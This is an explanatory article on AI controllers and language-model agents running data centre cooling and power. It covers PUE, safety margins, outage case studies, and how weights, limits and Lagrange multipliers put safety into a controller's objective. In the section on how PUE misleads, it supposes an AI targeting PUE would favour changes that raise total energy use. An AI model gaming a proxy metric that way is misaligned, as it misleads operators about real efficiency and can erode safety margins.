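# How AI agents managing data centre operations should handle conflicts between efficiency and safety

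## How AI systems run cooling and computing in data centres

A data centre is a building that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Large ones draw tens of megawatts, and a few buildings exceed 100 MW. Almost all of that electricity becomes heat, and a hall of working servers can overheat within minutes if its cooling stops. Operators have therefore traditionally run cooling plant by fixed rules, and colder than the servers need. Since the mid-2010s, some operators have given part of the work to AI systems, mostly to save energy. Some of these systems set water temperatures and fan speeds, some decide where and when computing jobs run, and the newest use language models to read alarms and manuals and to operate other software. The savings can come from removing waste or from running closer to the point at which equipment fails, and it takes some knowledge of the plant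 to tell which.

### Heat, from chip to outside air

In an air-cooled hall, fans inside each server pull cool air from a "cold aisle" across the chips and blow it into a "hot aisle" behind. Cooling units take in the hot air, pass it over pipes of chilled water and return it to the cold aisle. The warmed water flows to a chiller, a large refrigeration machine whose compressor moves the heat into a second loop of water. That loop runs to a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and carries the heat into the atmosphere. The compressor uses a lot of electricity, so many operators switch the chiller off whenever the weather allows the tower to cool the water without it.

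Some sites need less machinery because they cool with outside air. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes buildings that warm this air with server exhaust when it is too cold and mist it with water when it is too hot or dry. Meta keeps the air between 18 and 30 °C and the relative humidity between 13 and 80%. Air stores little heat, so the temperature in such a building climbs fast after a fault, whereas a tank of chilled water gives a plant more time to respond.

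The densest AI hardware is hard to cool with air, so many newer halls pump liquid to metal plates that sit directly on the chips. Meta's *Closed Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a mixture of water and glycol picks up heat in the servers, releases it in heat exchangers and returns in a sealed loop. Parker's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* (2026) reports that the latest servers from the chip maker NVIDIA use liquid to cool every component and accept coolant as warm as 45 °C. A dry cooler, essentially a radiator with fans, can cool liquid that warm without evaporating any water. Liquid cooling also introduces a new risk, because a leak puts liquid next to live electronics.

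### Power, from grid to chip

Electricity usually arrives at 110,000 volts or more, and transformers step it down in stages. It then passes through an uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries or sometimes a flywheel. If the grid fails, this supply immediately carries the load until diesel generators start and take over, which takes roughly 10 to 15 seconds. Distribution units then split the power into circuits for individual racks, the tall cabinets that hold the servers.

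Generators normally back up the cooling plant as well, but the batteries often do not. Where they do not, the servers keep producing heat during the changeover to generators while the chillers and pumps are stopped. Operators also install spare equipment to guard against failures. "N + 1" means one unit more than the load requires, so if a single pump or generator fails or is out for repair, the rest can still carry the load. Spare units cost money, and some use energy even when idle.

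### Setpoints, building controls and job schedulers

A setpoint is the value that a piece of equipment is meant to maintain, such as a water temperature of 20 °C. A simple controller measures the actual value, compares it with the setpoint, and opens a valve or speeds up a fan to close the gap. The building management system coordinates these controllers across the site by fixed rules and applies changes to setpoints. At Meta, three main control loops set the temperature, humidity and flow of the supply air. The airflow rule uses only the servers' power draw, the temperature of the cold aisle, and the difference in air pressure between the cold and hot aisles. This simple rule cannot capture some of the ways that conditions in one part of a hall affect conditions in another.

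*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan et al., 2025) reports that staff in most data centres still tune a separate controller for each cooling unit by hand, and do so conservatively to prevent overheating. Much of the potential energy saving would come from making these settings less conservative.

The computers have their own control software. A job scheduler assigns each piece of computing work to particular machines at a particular time, which also determines where heat appears. Packing work onto a few machines lets the others idle or switch off, but the busy ones form a hot spot that the cooling system must handle. Historically, one team has run the computing and another has run the power and cooling.

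### Power usage effectiveness

The industry's standard measure of facility efficiency is power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is total facility power divided by the power that the computing equipment uses. A perfect score would be 1.0. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) put the average at 1.52 across 644 responses. The Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centres, has found that the average has changed little for seven years, because operators have already made the cheap improvements. Newer buildings routinely reach 1.3 or better.

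A site with 10 MW of computing and the survey's average PUE of 1.52 draws 15.2 MW in all. The extra 5.2 MW goes to uses such as cooling, power conversion losses and lighting. If cooling takes 4 MW of it, software that cuts cooling energy by 30% saves 1.2 MW, which lowers the total to 14.0 MW and PUE to 1.40. The 30% cut in cooling energy therefore reduces the site's electricity use by only about 8%. The assumed 4 MW is 26% of the original total, towards the upper end of the 7–30% range for cooling that *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026) cites from the International Energy Agency.

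PUE works best for tracking one site over time, since climate and design differ so much between sites. It doesn't measure water use. It also counts the fans inside servers as computing equipment, so a warmer hall can improve the score even if those fans use more power. The ratio doesn't account for temperature or spare capacity, so a hall two degrees from shutdown can have the same PUE as one with a ten-degree margin.

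### Three kinds of system and four degrees of authority

A learned controller is trained on plant data to choose settings for cooling or power equipment. It does not read or write language. Some learned controllers predict the effects of many possible settings and pick the best. Others use reinforcement learning, in which the controller tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each result, and gradually learns to choose actions that lead to more reward.

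Trying random actions on a live data centre would be reckless, so engineers have found two other ways to train a control policy. Meta built a simulator from the physics of its buildings. Its engineers start from conditions that sensors recorded, sample possible airflow settings, use the simulator to estimate the resulting temperatures and energy use, and train the policy on the settings that score best. Zhan and colleagues learn from historical operating logs alone, without a simulator. This saves them from modelling the building's physics in detail but limits them to the conditions in the logs.

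In either case the controller normally sits above the existing controls and leaves them in place. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example from two commercial buildings, where a learned controller picked setpoints for a chiller plant and the ordinary equipment controls tracked them. The controller's reward was the negative of the energy used in each five-minute step. When no available action was safe, the plant went back to its standard operating sequence.

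On the computing side, scheduling software decides which machine runs each job, at what hour and sometimes at which site. It may use learned forecasts to make these decisions. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, describe one such system in production at a very large operator. It uses day-ahead forecasts and hourly limits on capacity to delay flexible jobs until hours when the grid's electricity is cleaner.

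A language-model agent is a system built on a large language model that reads documents and telemetry (sensor readings and logs) and acts through software tools. It can try to handle a fault that nobody wrote a rule for, but its possible actions are harder to list in advance than those of a learned controller, which can only output numbers for the settings that engineers connected to it. The distinction between the two is not absolute, and *LC-Opt* (2025) tests both on the same simulated liquid-cooled plant.

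The harm a mistake can do depends more on how much authority a system has than on what kind of system it is. Most cases fall into four levels of authority, and the examples here are illustrative.

| Degree of authority | In the cooling plant | In the computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Reading data | Flags a pump that is drawing more power than usual | Groups fifty alarms that share one cause |
| Advising | Proposes a warmer water setpoint for an engineer to enter | Recommends moving a job off a faulty machine |
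| Adjusting settings within ranges | Moves the water setpoint between two fixed bounds | Delays flexible jobs up to a fixed deadline |
| Changing configurations | Takes a chiller out of service | Removes machines from the cluster |

AI systems in data centres can have different levels of authority, from a learned controller that only gives advice to a language-model agent with permission to reconfigure machines. Donnellan and colleagues asked operators about tasks that roughly follow this range, and found that operators were less willing to allow AI the closer a task came to changing equipment.

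### Google's move from advice to control

Google's cooling system, the best-known case, went from recommending changes to making them itself in two years. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the earlier version, which Google developed with DeepMind, its AI laboratory. Using past readings of temperatures, power, pump speeds and setpoints from thousands of sensors, engineers trained a group of neural networks to predict future power usage effectiveness (PUE). Two further groups of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that a recommended action would not breach an operating limit. Staff then carried out the recommendations.

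Evans and Gao report that the system consistently cut cooling energy by 40% in tests on a live data centre. PUE overhead, the part of the ratio above 1.0, fell by 15%. These figures imply that cooling made up only about three-eighths of the overhead at that site; the system could not reduce most of the rest, including electrical losses. The published evidence was thin, consisting of a graph of one typical day in which PUE dropped when the recommendations were turned on and rose when they were turned off. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports later objections that the 40% figure had no peer review and that others could not reproduce it.

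By 2018 Google had given its AI system direct control of cooling at several sites, partly because operators found it laborious to carry out the system's recommendations by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how, every five minutes, the system takes a snapshot of the plant, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature, and selects the combination that uses the least energy within safety constraints. The on-site control system checks the instructions against its own limits before acting on them, and staff can return the plant to rule-based control at any time.

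The reported improvement over the historical baseline rose from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. This figure is not directly comparable with the 40% from 2016, because Gamble and Gao measured the electricity needed per unit of cooling and Google had deliberately confined the new system to a narrower range of operation. They attribute the rise to the growing supply of data, but weather may have contributed too. Dan Fuenffinger, a Google operator, praised the system for using winter conditions to make colder water, and a comparison with past performance cannot fully separate the effects of learning from those of the season.

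### What operators run in 2026

Start-ups led the early market for AI in data centre operations. Donnellan and colleagues report that the largest makers of data centre management software are now adding language models to their products, and that major cooling suppliers are building machine-learning models into theirs. Few operators have used such tools, and those who have tend not to share their results, so most public information comes from a handful of big operators and from companies that sell the tools.

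Learned controllers that act on cooling are the most established group. Meta's controller began to set supply airflow directly in a 2021 pilot, where it cut supply-fan energy by 20% on average and water use by 4%. Meta has since extended the approach to its air-cooled data centres, though most of its newest AI buildings use liquid cooling. Zhan and colleagues used their controller to run air-cooling units in a large production data centre, tested it for 2,000 hours, and saved 14–21% of energy. Results this well tested are unusual in the field. Of 28 control studies that Ullah and colleagues classified from abstracts, 18 used only simulation and only five were tested on physical hardware or in a working facility.

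Jim Gao, co-author of both Google accounts, later founded Phaidra with two colleagues. The company sells one product that controls cooling and another that only reads data. The first, a liquid-cooling "agent", is a learned controller that Phaidra trained in simulation before deploying it. Phaidra designed it to smooth out the temperature spikes that occur when thousands of AI chips start and stop work together, so that operators can run the coolant warmer. In March 2026 Phaidra announced work on this kind of cooling management with NVIDIA and the cloud company CoreWeave. The second product, Prism, is an assistant built on a language model. *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* (Salivio, 2026) reports that Aligned Data Centers is installing Prism across its sites to search building and power telemetry for early signs of trouble and to answer staff's questions in ordinary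 language.

NVIDIA uses language-model agents on its own computing clusters, mainly to investigate and advise. *How NVIDIA Uses AI Agents to Streamline AI Factory Operations* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes agents that specialise in areas such as hardware and job recovery. They trace a failure across several layers of the system and recommend a remedy. The company stresses read-only investigation, with engineers reviewing the evidence before they act, but its design diagram also includes running commands to resolve a fault.

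Microsoft has gone further on the computing side. The abstract of *Supercomputers and AI Agents for Self-Remediation at Azure High Performance Computing* (2026), a QCon AI talk scheduled for mid-December, describes agents that already handle routine failures among the AI chips in Microsoft's US data centres. The agents can choose only from a fixed list of actions, and the design includes a way to hand a case to a person.

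Other systems that take actions themselves are at the trial stage. NTT Data and the air-conditioning maker Daikin planned a trial, starting in July, of software that predicts server temperatures and adjusts cooling to match, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*. Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026) describes Honeywell's Forge Cognition, which uses AI agents to coordinate actions across a building's existing systems. Honeywell is piloting it on an NVIDIA campus and selling it for many kinds of facilities.

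Some of the most drastic automatic actions in a data centre still follow rules written by people. *Manage Liquid-Cooled AI Factories with NVIDIA Mission Control* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes software that links the cluster's management system to the building management system so that both can respond to a coolant leak. Engineers configure a policy for each scale of leak, from a single device to a whole building. When sensors detect liquid, the software looks up the location and the number of devices affected, and the policy determines whether to stop jobs, isolate machines, cut power circuits or close cooling valves.

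## Efficiency, safety margin and when they conflict

A data centre's efficiency is the amount of useful computing work it does per unit of input, mainly electricity. PUE covers only part of this, because it doesn't measure how much work the computers do with their power. In their 2026 survey, Donnellan and colleagues found that 79% of operators track PUE for sustainability purposes and only 37% track server utilisation, the share of a server's capacity in use. One reason is that companies renting out space cannot see how much their customers' machines are used.

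### How PUE can mislead

Because PUE counts server fans as computing, it can improve while the site uses more electricity. Suppose a site draws 1,000 kW for computing, including 50 kW for the fans inside the servers, and 300 kW for everything else. Its PUE is 1.30. The operator supplies warmer air, which saves 30 kW of cooling but makes the server fans spin 20% faster. A fan's power rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so the fans now draw about 86 kW. The site's total has risen from 1,300 to 1,306 kW, but its PUE has fallen to 1.26.

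The opposite can happen when an operator switches off idle servers. If the same hall sheds 200 kW of useless computing load and its overhead falls by only 20 kW, the site saves 220 kW but its PUE worsens to 1.35. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) reports this pattern in a year of records from Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US. Frontier's PUE stays near 1.05 for most of the year but rises noticeably when computing load is low, because some pump and fan power is fixed.

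An AI system with PUE as its target would therefore have a reason to make the first change and avoid the second. Total site energy for the same amount of computing work is a better target, although it is harder to measure and still leaves out water use.

### Margin for people, equipment and service

A safety margin is the distance between normal running and harm. Operators can measure it in degrees below a temperature limit, in minutes until the hall would reach that limit without cooling, in spare machines or in spare electrical capacity. Having plenty of one kind doesn't make up for lacking another. For example, if a hall overheats two minutes after losing cooling, a spare chiller that takes three minutes to start can't prevent it.

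It also matters whether the margin protects people, equipment or service, meaning the computing that customers rely on. The worst harm is to people, mostly from fire and electricity. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) lists a lithium-ion battery fire that injured staff at a South Korean government facility in 2025, and a fire the same year that killed people at a telephone exchange in Cairo. Manufacturers usually state the limits of equipment as temperatures. Service can fail well before any equipment breaks.

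Safety goals can conflict with each other. Servers that shut themselves down when they get too hot protect the hardware but interrupt the service. Sensitive smoke detectors linked to sprinklers are the best defence against battery fires, according to Donnellan and colleagues, but may cause more precautionary outages than other systems. An instruction to "keep the data centre safe" is therefore ambiguous, because a controller could follow it either by keeping hot servers running to maintain availability or by shutting them down to protect the hardware.

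A loss of service is not always the mildest outcome. In June 2026, chillers failed during record heat at a data centre in the grounds of Queen Alexandra Hospital in Portsmouth, England. ServerNews' *Британская больница Queen Alexandra объявила о критическом инциденте* (2026) reports that the hospital had to postpone some appointments and procedures.

### Illustration: the time lost to warmer air

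Suppose a hall's servers draw 1 MW, and its air, servers and other contents absorb 20 MJ of heat for every degree they warm. One megawatt is one megajoule per second, so without cooling the hall warms by 0.05 °C a second, or 3 °C a minute. If the supply air starts at 24 °C, it reaches 35 °C after 220 seconds. If it starts at 27 °C, it takes 160 seconds. Starting three degrees warmer shortens the time available by a minute, or just over a quarter.

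Whether that minute matters depends on how long recovery takes. If cooling returns within 15 seconds, both halls stay within their limits. If it returns after three minutes, the warmer hall passed its limit 20 seconds earlier, while the cooler one still has 40 seconds left. An operator who looked only at average temperatures would see no difference between the halls until the cooling failed.

Doubling the assumed heat capacity, for instance by adding a tank of chilled water and battery-powered pumps, would double both times, and even the warmer hall would then survive a three-minute interruption. An operator can therefore sometimes keep the energy saving and recover the lost time by adding equipment.

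### Savings that use up margin

Efficiency and safety truly conflict when saving energy reduces the safety margin. Raising the supply air temperature is the simplest example, and raising the water temperature has the same effect. In *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, Jadhav and Liu built a model of Frontier's water cooling and used it to replay all of 2023, searching for the water temperature and flow that would use the least energy. The equipment can accept return water of up to 45 °C, but they set their limit at 42 °C to keep a three-degree margin. They also restricted how fast the settings could change.

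The optimised plant used 27.8% less pump and cooling-tower energy. It supplied water at 22.6 °C on average, up from 20.1 °C, and pumped about a quarter less of it. The return water had stayed well below its 42 °C limit all year in the real plant, but in the optimised plant it ran close to that limit through the summer week that the study examines in detail. It exceeded the limit in nine of the 47,186 ten-minute steps, by up to 0.9 °C. It was still two degrees below the equipment limit, but the pumps were already at full capacity in all nine steps. If a pump had failed then, the controller could not have increased the flow to compensate.

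Running fewer machines can also improve efficiency while reducing the safety margin. Switching off a lightly loaded chiller saves the power it needs just to keep running. The chiller still counts as a spare, but it now protects the hall only if it starts in time.

Backup batteries offer a third way to trade margin for money. An operator can charge them when electricity is cheap and draw on them when it is expensive. A battery that could carry the load for five minutes can carry it for only three after giving up 40% of its charge. That is still far longer than a generator normally takes to start, but it leaves less time to recover if the generator fails on its first attempt. Donnellan and colleagues asked 129 respondents who had had major power-related outages for the most common causes, and 28% named generators. They also warn that trading power, or cutting demand when the grid is under stress,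 may add to the risks at sites with large power plants of their own.

### Savings that leave margin intact

Some apparent conflicts come from rules of thumb that don't hold for the plant in question, such as the rule that every extra machine running is waste. Gamble and Gao report that operators learned from the advisory version of Google's cooling AI to spread the cooling load across more equipment rather than less. They don't explain why this saved energy, but a likely reason is that a fan's power use rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so two cooling units at half speed move about as much air as one at full speed for about a quarter of the power. If one stops, the other is already running and only has to speed up. With older constant-speed equipment, running an extra machine can increase energy use.

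Google's later system made cold water in winter, which contradicts another rule, that colder water always takes more energy. When the outside air is cold, a cooling tower can chill water with very little energy, and colder water removes the same heat with less pumping and fan power. It also gives the hall a few more degrees of safety margin. In summer, when a chiller would have to cool the water, the same setting could waste energy.

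According to Gamble and Gao, Google gave up some energy savings for safety and reliability by keeping the system's operating range narrow. Google planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

It can be hard to prove that removing even plain waste does not reduce the safety margin. In their earlier study of Frontier, Jadhav and Liu trained a model to predict how much power the supporting equipment should draw in given conditions, and counted anything above the prediction as excess. The excess came to about 85 MWh in the year, less than 2% of what that equipment used. They estimated that making the supply water at most 1.5 °C warmer and reducing its flow by at most 10% could have recovered up to 96% of the excess.

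The study's weak point is that its calculation reduces the flow but keeps the recorded return temperatures. In a real plant, less water carrying the same heat would come back warmer. The study makes a good case that the energy use was avoidable, but it doesn't establish how many degrees of margin the operator would have given up to avoid it.

### How often data centres fail

Donnellan and colleagues found that 47% of 715 respondents to an Uptime Institute survey had an outage with some impact in the three years to spring 2026, down from 74% in 2020. Most of these outages were minor, and one in ten was serious or severe. About 13% of organisations had an outage that respondents rated "significant" or worse in those three years, or a little over 4% a year. The rate per building is probably lower, since many organisations run several.

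Power was the main cause in 56% of the most recent cases. Of the respondents who had an outage, 89% thought that better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it. Costs are rising. Among respondents with a significant or worse outage, 71% put the cost at $100,000 or more, and 19% at over $1 million. Only 77 respondents answered the cost question, so these percentages are rough.

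DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* reports figures from a different source, the Energy Incident Register. Both trends can be true, because the register's count can rise with the number of data centres while each one becomes more reliable. Neither source shows whether AI control has made outages rarer or more common, and the survey's list of causes has no category for AI control.

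### Three cooling failures

The best-known cooling failure of recent years, which did not involve AI, happened on 28 November 2025, when a data centre near Chicago overheated and halted trading for more than ten hours at CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges. According to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025), CyrusOne, which owns the building, said that staff and contractors had overloaded the cooling system by not following the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather. CME added that the first repair attempts made things worse and caused several chillers to fail.

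Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025) cites a confidential report that the first technical problems appeared about 12 hours before the outage, which left time to act. CME also had a backup site near New York but chose not to switch to it, because the information it had suggested a short interruption. The warning time and the backup site were both safety margin, but neither prevented the outage. CyrusOne has since added spare cooling, more engineers on site and new cold-weather procedures, according to Insurance Journal's *CME Data Center Bolsters Backup Cooling After 10-Hour Outage* (2025).

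Google Cloud (2026) describes a failure that began with a three-millisecond voltage drop on 15 July 2026 at a building in the Netherlands run by another company. The drop knocked a chiller controller offline, so it never restarted the water pumps. The chillers still had power, but they shut down because no water was flowing. The alternative source of cooling was unavailable because of construction work. Staff eventually restored the flow by switching the pumps to manual control. None of the causes that Google lists involves AI.

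The hall reached 44 °C about two hours after the pumps stopped, far longer than the few minutes in the illustration above. Real halls differ in load and in how much heat their structure absorbs. But the hall temperature was a poor guide to the time available. Some network switches passed 60 °C within 41 minutes, and six storage clusters shut down from heat almost an hour before the hall reached 44 °C. Google's engineers received their alert about rising hall temperatures 80 minutes after the pumps stopped.

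The power margin also failed in the same incident. When one of the two electrical feeds was lost, three rows of equipment had to switch to the other. Two did, but the third overloaded a breaker and lost power. Google traced this to a discrepancy in how equipment had been placed on that row. An AI system that relied on the building's design documents would have assumed spare cooling and power that the building did not have that day.

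Spare cooling units can also fail together. Microsoft described an event in its West Europe region in which a dip in power took every cooling unit offline (quoted in w.media's *‘Thermal Event’ at Microsoft Azure data center causes an outage*).

In the third case, an Amazon data centre in northern Virginia overheated on 7 May 2026, and servers shut down automatically to prevent damage. Cooling returned to its earlier level after about 21 hours, according to Amazon's updates, which are reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By 'Thermal Event'* reports that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, had trouble for roughly seven of those hours. Amazon's updates don't mention AI, but no explanation of why the cooling fell short has been published, so this case isn't evidence either way.

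### Illustration: the price of a little more risk

Suppose an AI system saves 0.1 MW all year by running a hall closer to its limits. That is 876 MWh, worth about $70,000 at $80 per MWh. The saving is worthwhile only if the added yearly chance of an outage, multiplied by the cost of an outage, is less than $70,000. If an outage costs $1 million, a rise of 7 percentage points in that chance cancels the saving, and if it costs $50 million, a rise of 0.14 points does.

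Seven points is more than the whole yearly rate of significant outages that the survey implies, so an operator facing a $1 million loss could take on noticeable extra risk and still come out ahead. At $50 million, the limit is only 0.14 points, or one additional outage in about 700 years of operation, which no trial can detect. Even the 2,000-hour test by Zhan and colleagues, which was long for this field, lasted only about twelve weeks. A trial without an outage is therefore weak evidence that a saving is worth its risk, and operators have to judge from temperatures, recovery times, the condition of spare equipment and near misses.

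The money saved can be modest even at a very large site. At the same electricity price, the 27.8% saving in the Frontier simulation is worth about $40,000 a year.

### Who bears the loss

The two outage costs in the illustration could describe the same event. Suppose an outage costs the operator $1 million in repairs and compensation, and costs its customers, and their customers, another $49 million. The operator would gain by accepting a 1-point rise in yearly risk to save $70,000, because its own expected loss would rise by only $10,000. But the total expected loss, including customers' losses, would rise by $500,000, far more than the saving.

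Contracts close some of this gap. A service-level agreement, which commits the operator to a certain availability, usually provides compensation when the operator falls short. Energy Connects reports that many leases also let tenants leave after repeated outages, and that Goldman Sachs paused a planned $1.3 billion bond sale for CyrusOne after the CME failure. Penalties like these give an operator good reason to fear a widely publicised failure, but they are less likely to reflect a slight rise in risk that has not yet caused one.

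Contracts also do nothing for people who didn't sign them. During the CME outage, currency dealers who normally use the exchange's futures to set prices lost that information, and at least one non-bank dealer stopped quoting, according to *CME futures outage caused FX spot pricing problems*. The patients in Portsmouth had no contract with a data centre either, and it is hard to put a dollar value on a postponed operation.

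The operator usually decides how warm the hall runs, and therefore how much risk these other people face. If the operator builds a penalty for overheating into an AI system's objective, it has to choose whose losses to count. A penalty based on its own $1 million loss would let the system accept fifty times as much added risk for the same saving as one based on the full $50 million loss.

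## Putting safety in the objective: weights, limits and priority orders

A penalty for overheating is only one way to build safety into a controller's goal. Engineers can instead set a temperature limit, cap the chance of a failure, or rank safety so far above energy that no saving can outweigh it. The choice affects how the plant runs. Suppose a controller can run a hall for a day in four ways, with these invented figures:

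| Plan | Cooling energy | Highest planned temperature | Chance that servers shut down from heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 MWh | 23 °C | 0.010% |
| B | 9.0 MWh | 24 °C | 0.012% |
| C | 8.2 MWh | 26 °C | 0.5% |
| D | 7.8 MWh | 28 °C | 4% |

### Four ways to state the goal

In the formulas below, x is a plan, E(x) is the cost of its energy and R(x) is the chance that servers shut down. A weighted objective adds energy and risk into a single score:

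minimise E(x) + w × R(x)

The weight w is the dollar amount that a shutdown counts for in the score. At $80 per MWh, plan D costs $32 less than plan C but raises the chance of a shutdown by 3.5 percentage points, so D scores better if w is below about $900. Above that the controller picks C, above about $13,000 it picks B, and above $4 million it picks A. Many versions penalise temperature instead of the chance of a shutdown. *Electricity Price-Aware Scheduling of Data Center Cooling* (2025), for example, adds the electricity bill to separate penalties for air above and below the safe range.

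Another option is to take safety out of the score and make it a condition:

minimise E(x) subject to T(x) ≤ Tmax

Here T(x) is the highest planned temperature. With a limit of 27 °C, the controller picks C, the plan that uses the least energy while staying below the limit. *Optimized Thermal-Aware Job Scheduling and Control of Data Centers* (2016) states the goal this way, minimising the combined power of the cooling and the racks while keeping every rack at or below a safe temperature. Because warmer supply air usually saves energy, the lowest-power solution tends to have at least one rack right at its limit. Any margin the operator wants must therefore be built into the limit.

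Software can enforce some limits more firmly than others. A hard limit, such as a minimum fan speed, applies to the system's own actions, so software can check it with certainty before acting. A predicted limit, such as a maximum room temperature, applies to a future condition, so it is only as reliable as the forecast. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) report the same difference on electricity grids, where restricting the actions is straightforward but keeping the resulting state of the grid within bounds is the main difficulty.

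A limit can also apply to a total over time. According to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), one of the most popular forms keeps the expected sum of a safety cost under a threshold. Yang, Li and colleagues point out in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023) that the cost in any particular run can still be far too high. For example, a limit of one degree-hour of overheating a week on average allows 51 weeks with no overheating followed by one with 52 degree-hours.

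A cap on probability limits the risk directly:

minimise E(x) subject to R(x) ≤ δ

If δ is 0.1% a day, the controller picks B. The period matters because a 1% chance of a shutdown each day amounts to a 97% chance of at least one in a year. Under a cap on the chance of exceeding a temperature, a breach of a tenth of a degree also counts the same as one of ten degrees.

Limiting the expected number of unsafe time steps to δ also caps the probability of at least one unsafe step at δ, because that probability can't be greater than the expected number. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this link and notes that the reverse doesn't hold, so a cap on the probability doesn't guarantee the same limit on the expected number. If a breach typically lasts an hour, or twelve five-minute steps, limiting the expected number of unsafe steps to 0.01 a day allows a breach on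 one day in 1,200, while a 1% cap on the daily probability would allow one in 100.

A strict priority order compares risk first and uses energy only to break ties:

minimise R(x), then minimise E(x) among the plans with the lowest R(x)

The controller picks A. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because it works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) developed learning methods that follow such an order and proved that they converge to the right behaviour.

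Engineers can combine these forms. One of the controllers in *DataCenterGym* (2026), a data centre simulator, treats temperature and capacity as firm limits but allows breaches of less important limits, with a penalty.

### How a Lagrange multiplier turns a limit into a weight

It is often easier to choose a limit than a weight. An operator may know that a 0.1% daily risk is acceptable without knowing which price per shutdown would produce it. A Lagrange multiplier, written λ, is a weight that software adjusts until the limit holds. The controller minimises

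E(x) + λ × (R(x) − δ)

and after each round the software updates the multiplier:

new λ = λ + η × (R(x) − δ), or zero if that is negative

The step size η sets how fast λ changes. While the risk is above the cap, λ rises and safety counts for more. While the risk is below the cap, λ falls and the controller can save more energy.

In the example, λ starts at zero and the controller picks D, the cheapest plan. Its 4% risk is far above the 0.1% cap, so λ rises until the controller switches to C and then, when λ reaches about $13,000, to B. Plan B is safer than the cap requires, so λ drifts down and the controller goes back to C. It ends up alternating between the two, using C on about 18% of days, and the average risk is exactly 0.1%. But on the days it uses C, the risk is five times the cap. An operator who wants the cap to hold every day has to apply it to each day separately.

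The value at which λ settles gives the marginal cost of safety, here about $13,000 per shutdown avoided. The operator can compare this with the cost of a shutdown.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for stating any non-negotiable requirement as a limit. In one experiment they trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. When they used a multiplier instead, 15 of 20 step sizes hit it. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable weight. Their argument about accountability matters more for a data centre. Anyone can check whether a limit of 27 °C is being met, and raising it to 28 °C is a visible change, whereas lowering a weight from 0.5 to 0.2 looks like routine tuning.

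Sometimes no weight gives the right answer. Suppose running two chillers costs $1,000 a day with negligible risk, running one with the other on standby costs $900 with a 0.6% risk, and running one without a standby costs $700 with a 1% risk. Under a daily risk cap of 0.8%, the standby arrangement is the cheapest option allowed. But it beats two chillers only if the weight is below about $17,000, and no standby only if the weight is above $50,000. A basic multiplier has the same problem, because at any moment it is just a weight. With so few options, software can discard those that break the cap and pick the cheapest of the rest.

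*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives another example, in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two places. No fixed weights produce that behaviour. The paper's method keeps updating the multipliers while the agent operates, which raises the reward for being in whichever place it has visited too little. Sharing running hours between two pumps is a similar problem.

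A multiplier also fails if the limit is impossible to meet. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) trained controllers to heat a simulated house with no temperature breaches. The house sometimes started outside the comfort range, so every controller had some breaches and the multiplier kept rising. It reached the researchers' ceiling of 100 in all ten runs, which left the controllers following a weighted objective with a fixed weight of 100.

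### The reward function of a controller in production

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the study by Zhan and colleagues described earlier, used a weighted objective in a working data centre. Reinforcement learning maximises a reward, so the formula subtracts each cost:

r = r₀ − β₁ Σ f³ − β₂ Σ ln(1 + exp(Tc − ρc)) − β₃ Σ v − β₄ Σ ln(1 + exp(Ta − ρa))

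The sums run over all the cooling units or all the sensors, and each β is a weight.

- r₀ is a constant that keeps the reward positive.
- f is a unit's fan speed as a fraction of its maximum. The formula cubes it to match fan power.
- Tc is the reading of a cold-aisle sensor and ρc is the threshold for it, 25 °C in the production rooms.
- v is how far a unit's chilled-water valve is open, which slightly affects the energy used elsewhere in the plant.
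- Ta is the temperature of the air leaving a unit. Zhan and colleagues added this term and its threshold, ρa, after consulting engineers at the site.

The temperature penalty rises smoothly through the threshold. Before weighting, a sensor adds 0.05 at three degrees below the threshold, 0.31 at one degree below, 0.69 at the threshold and 1.31 at one degree above.

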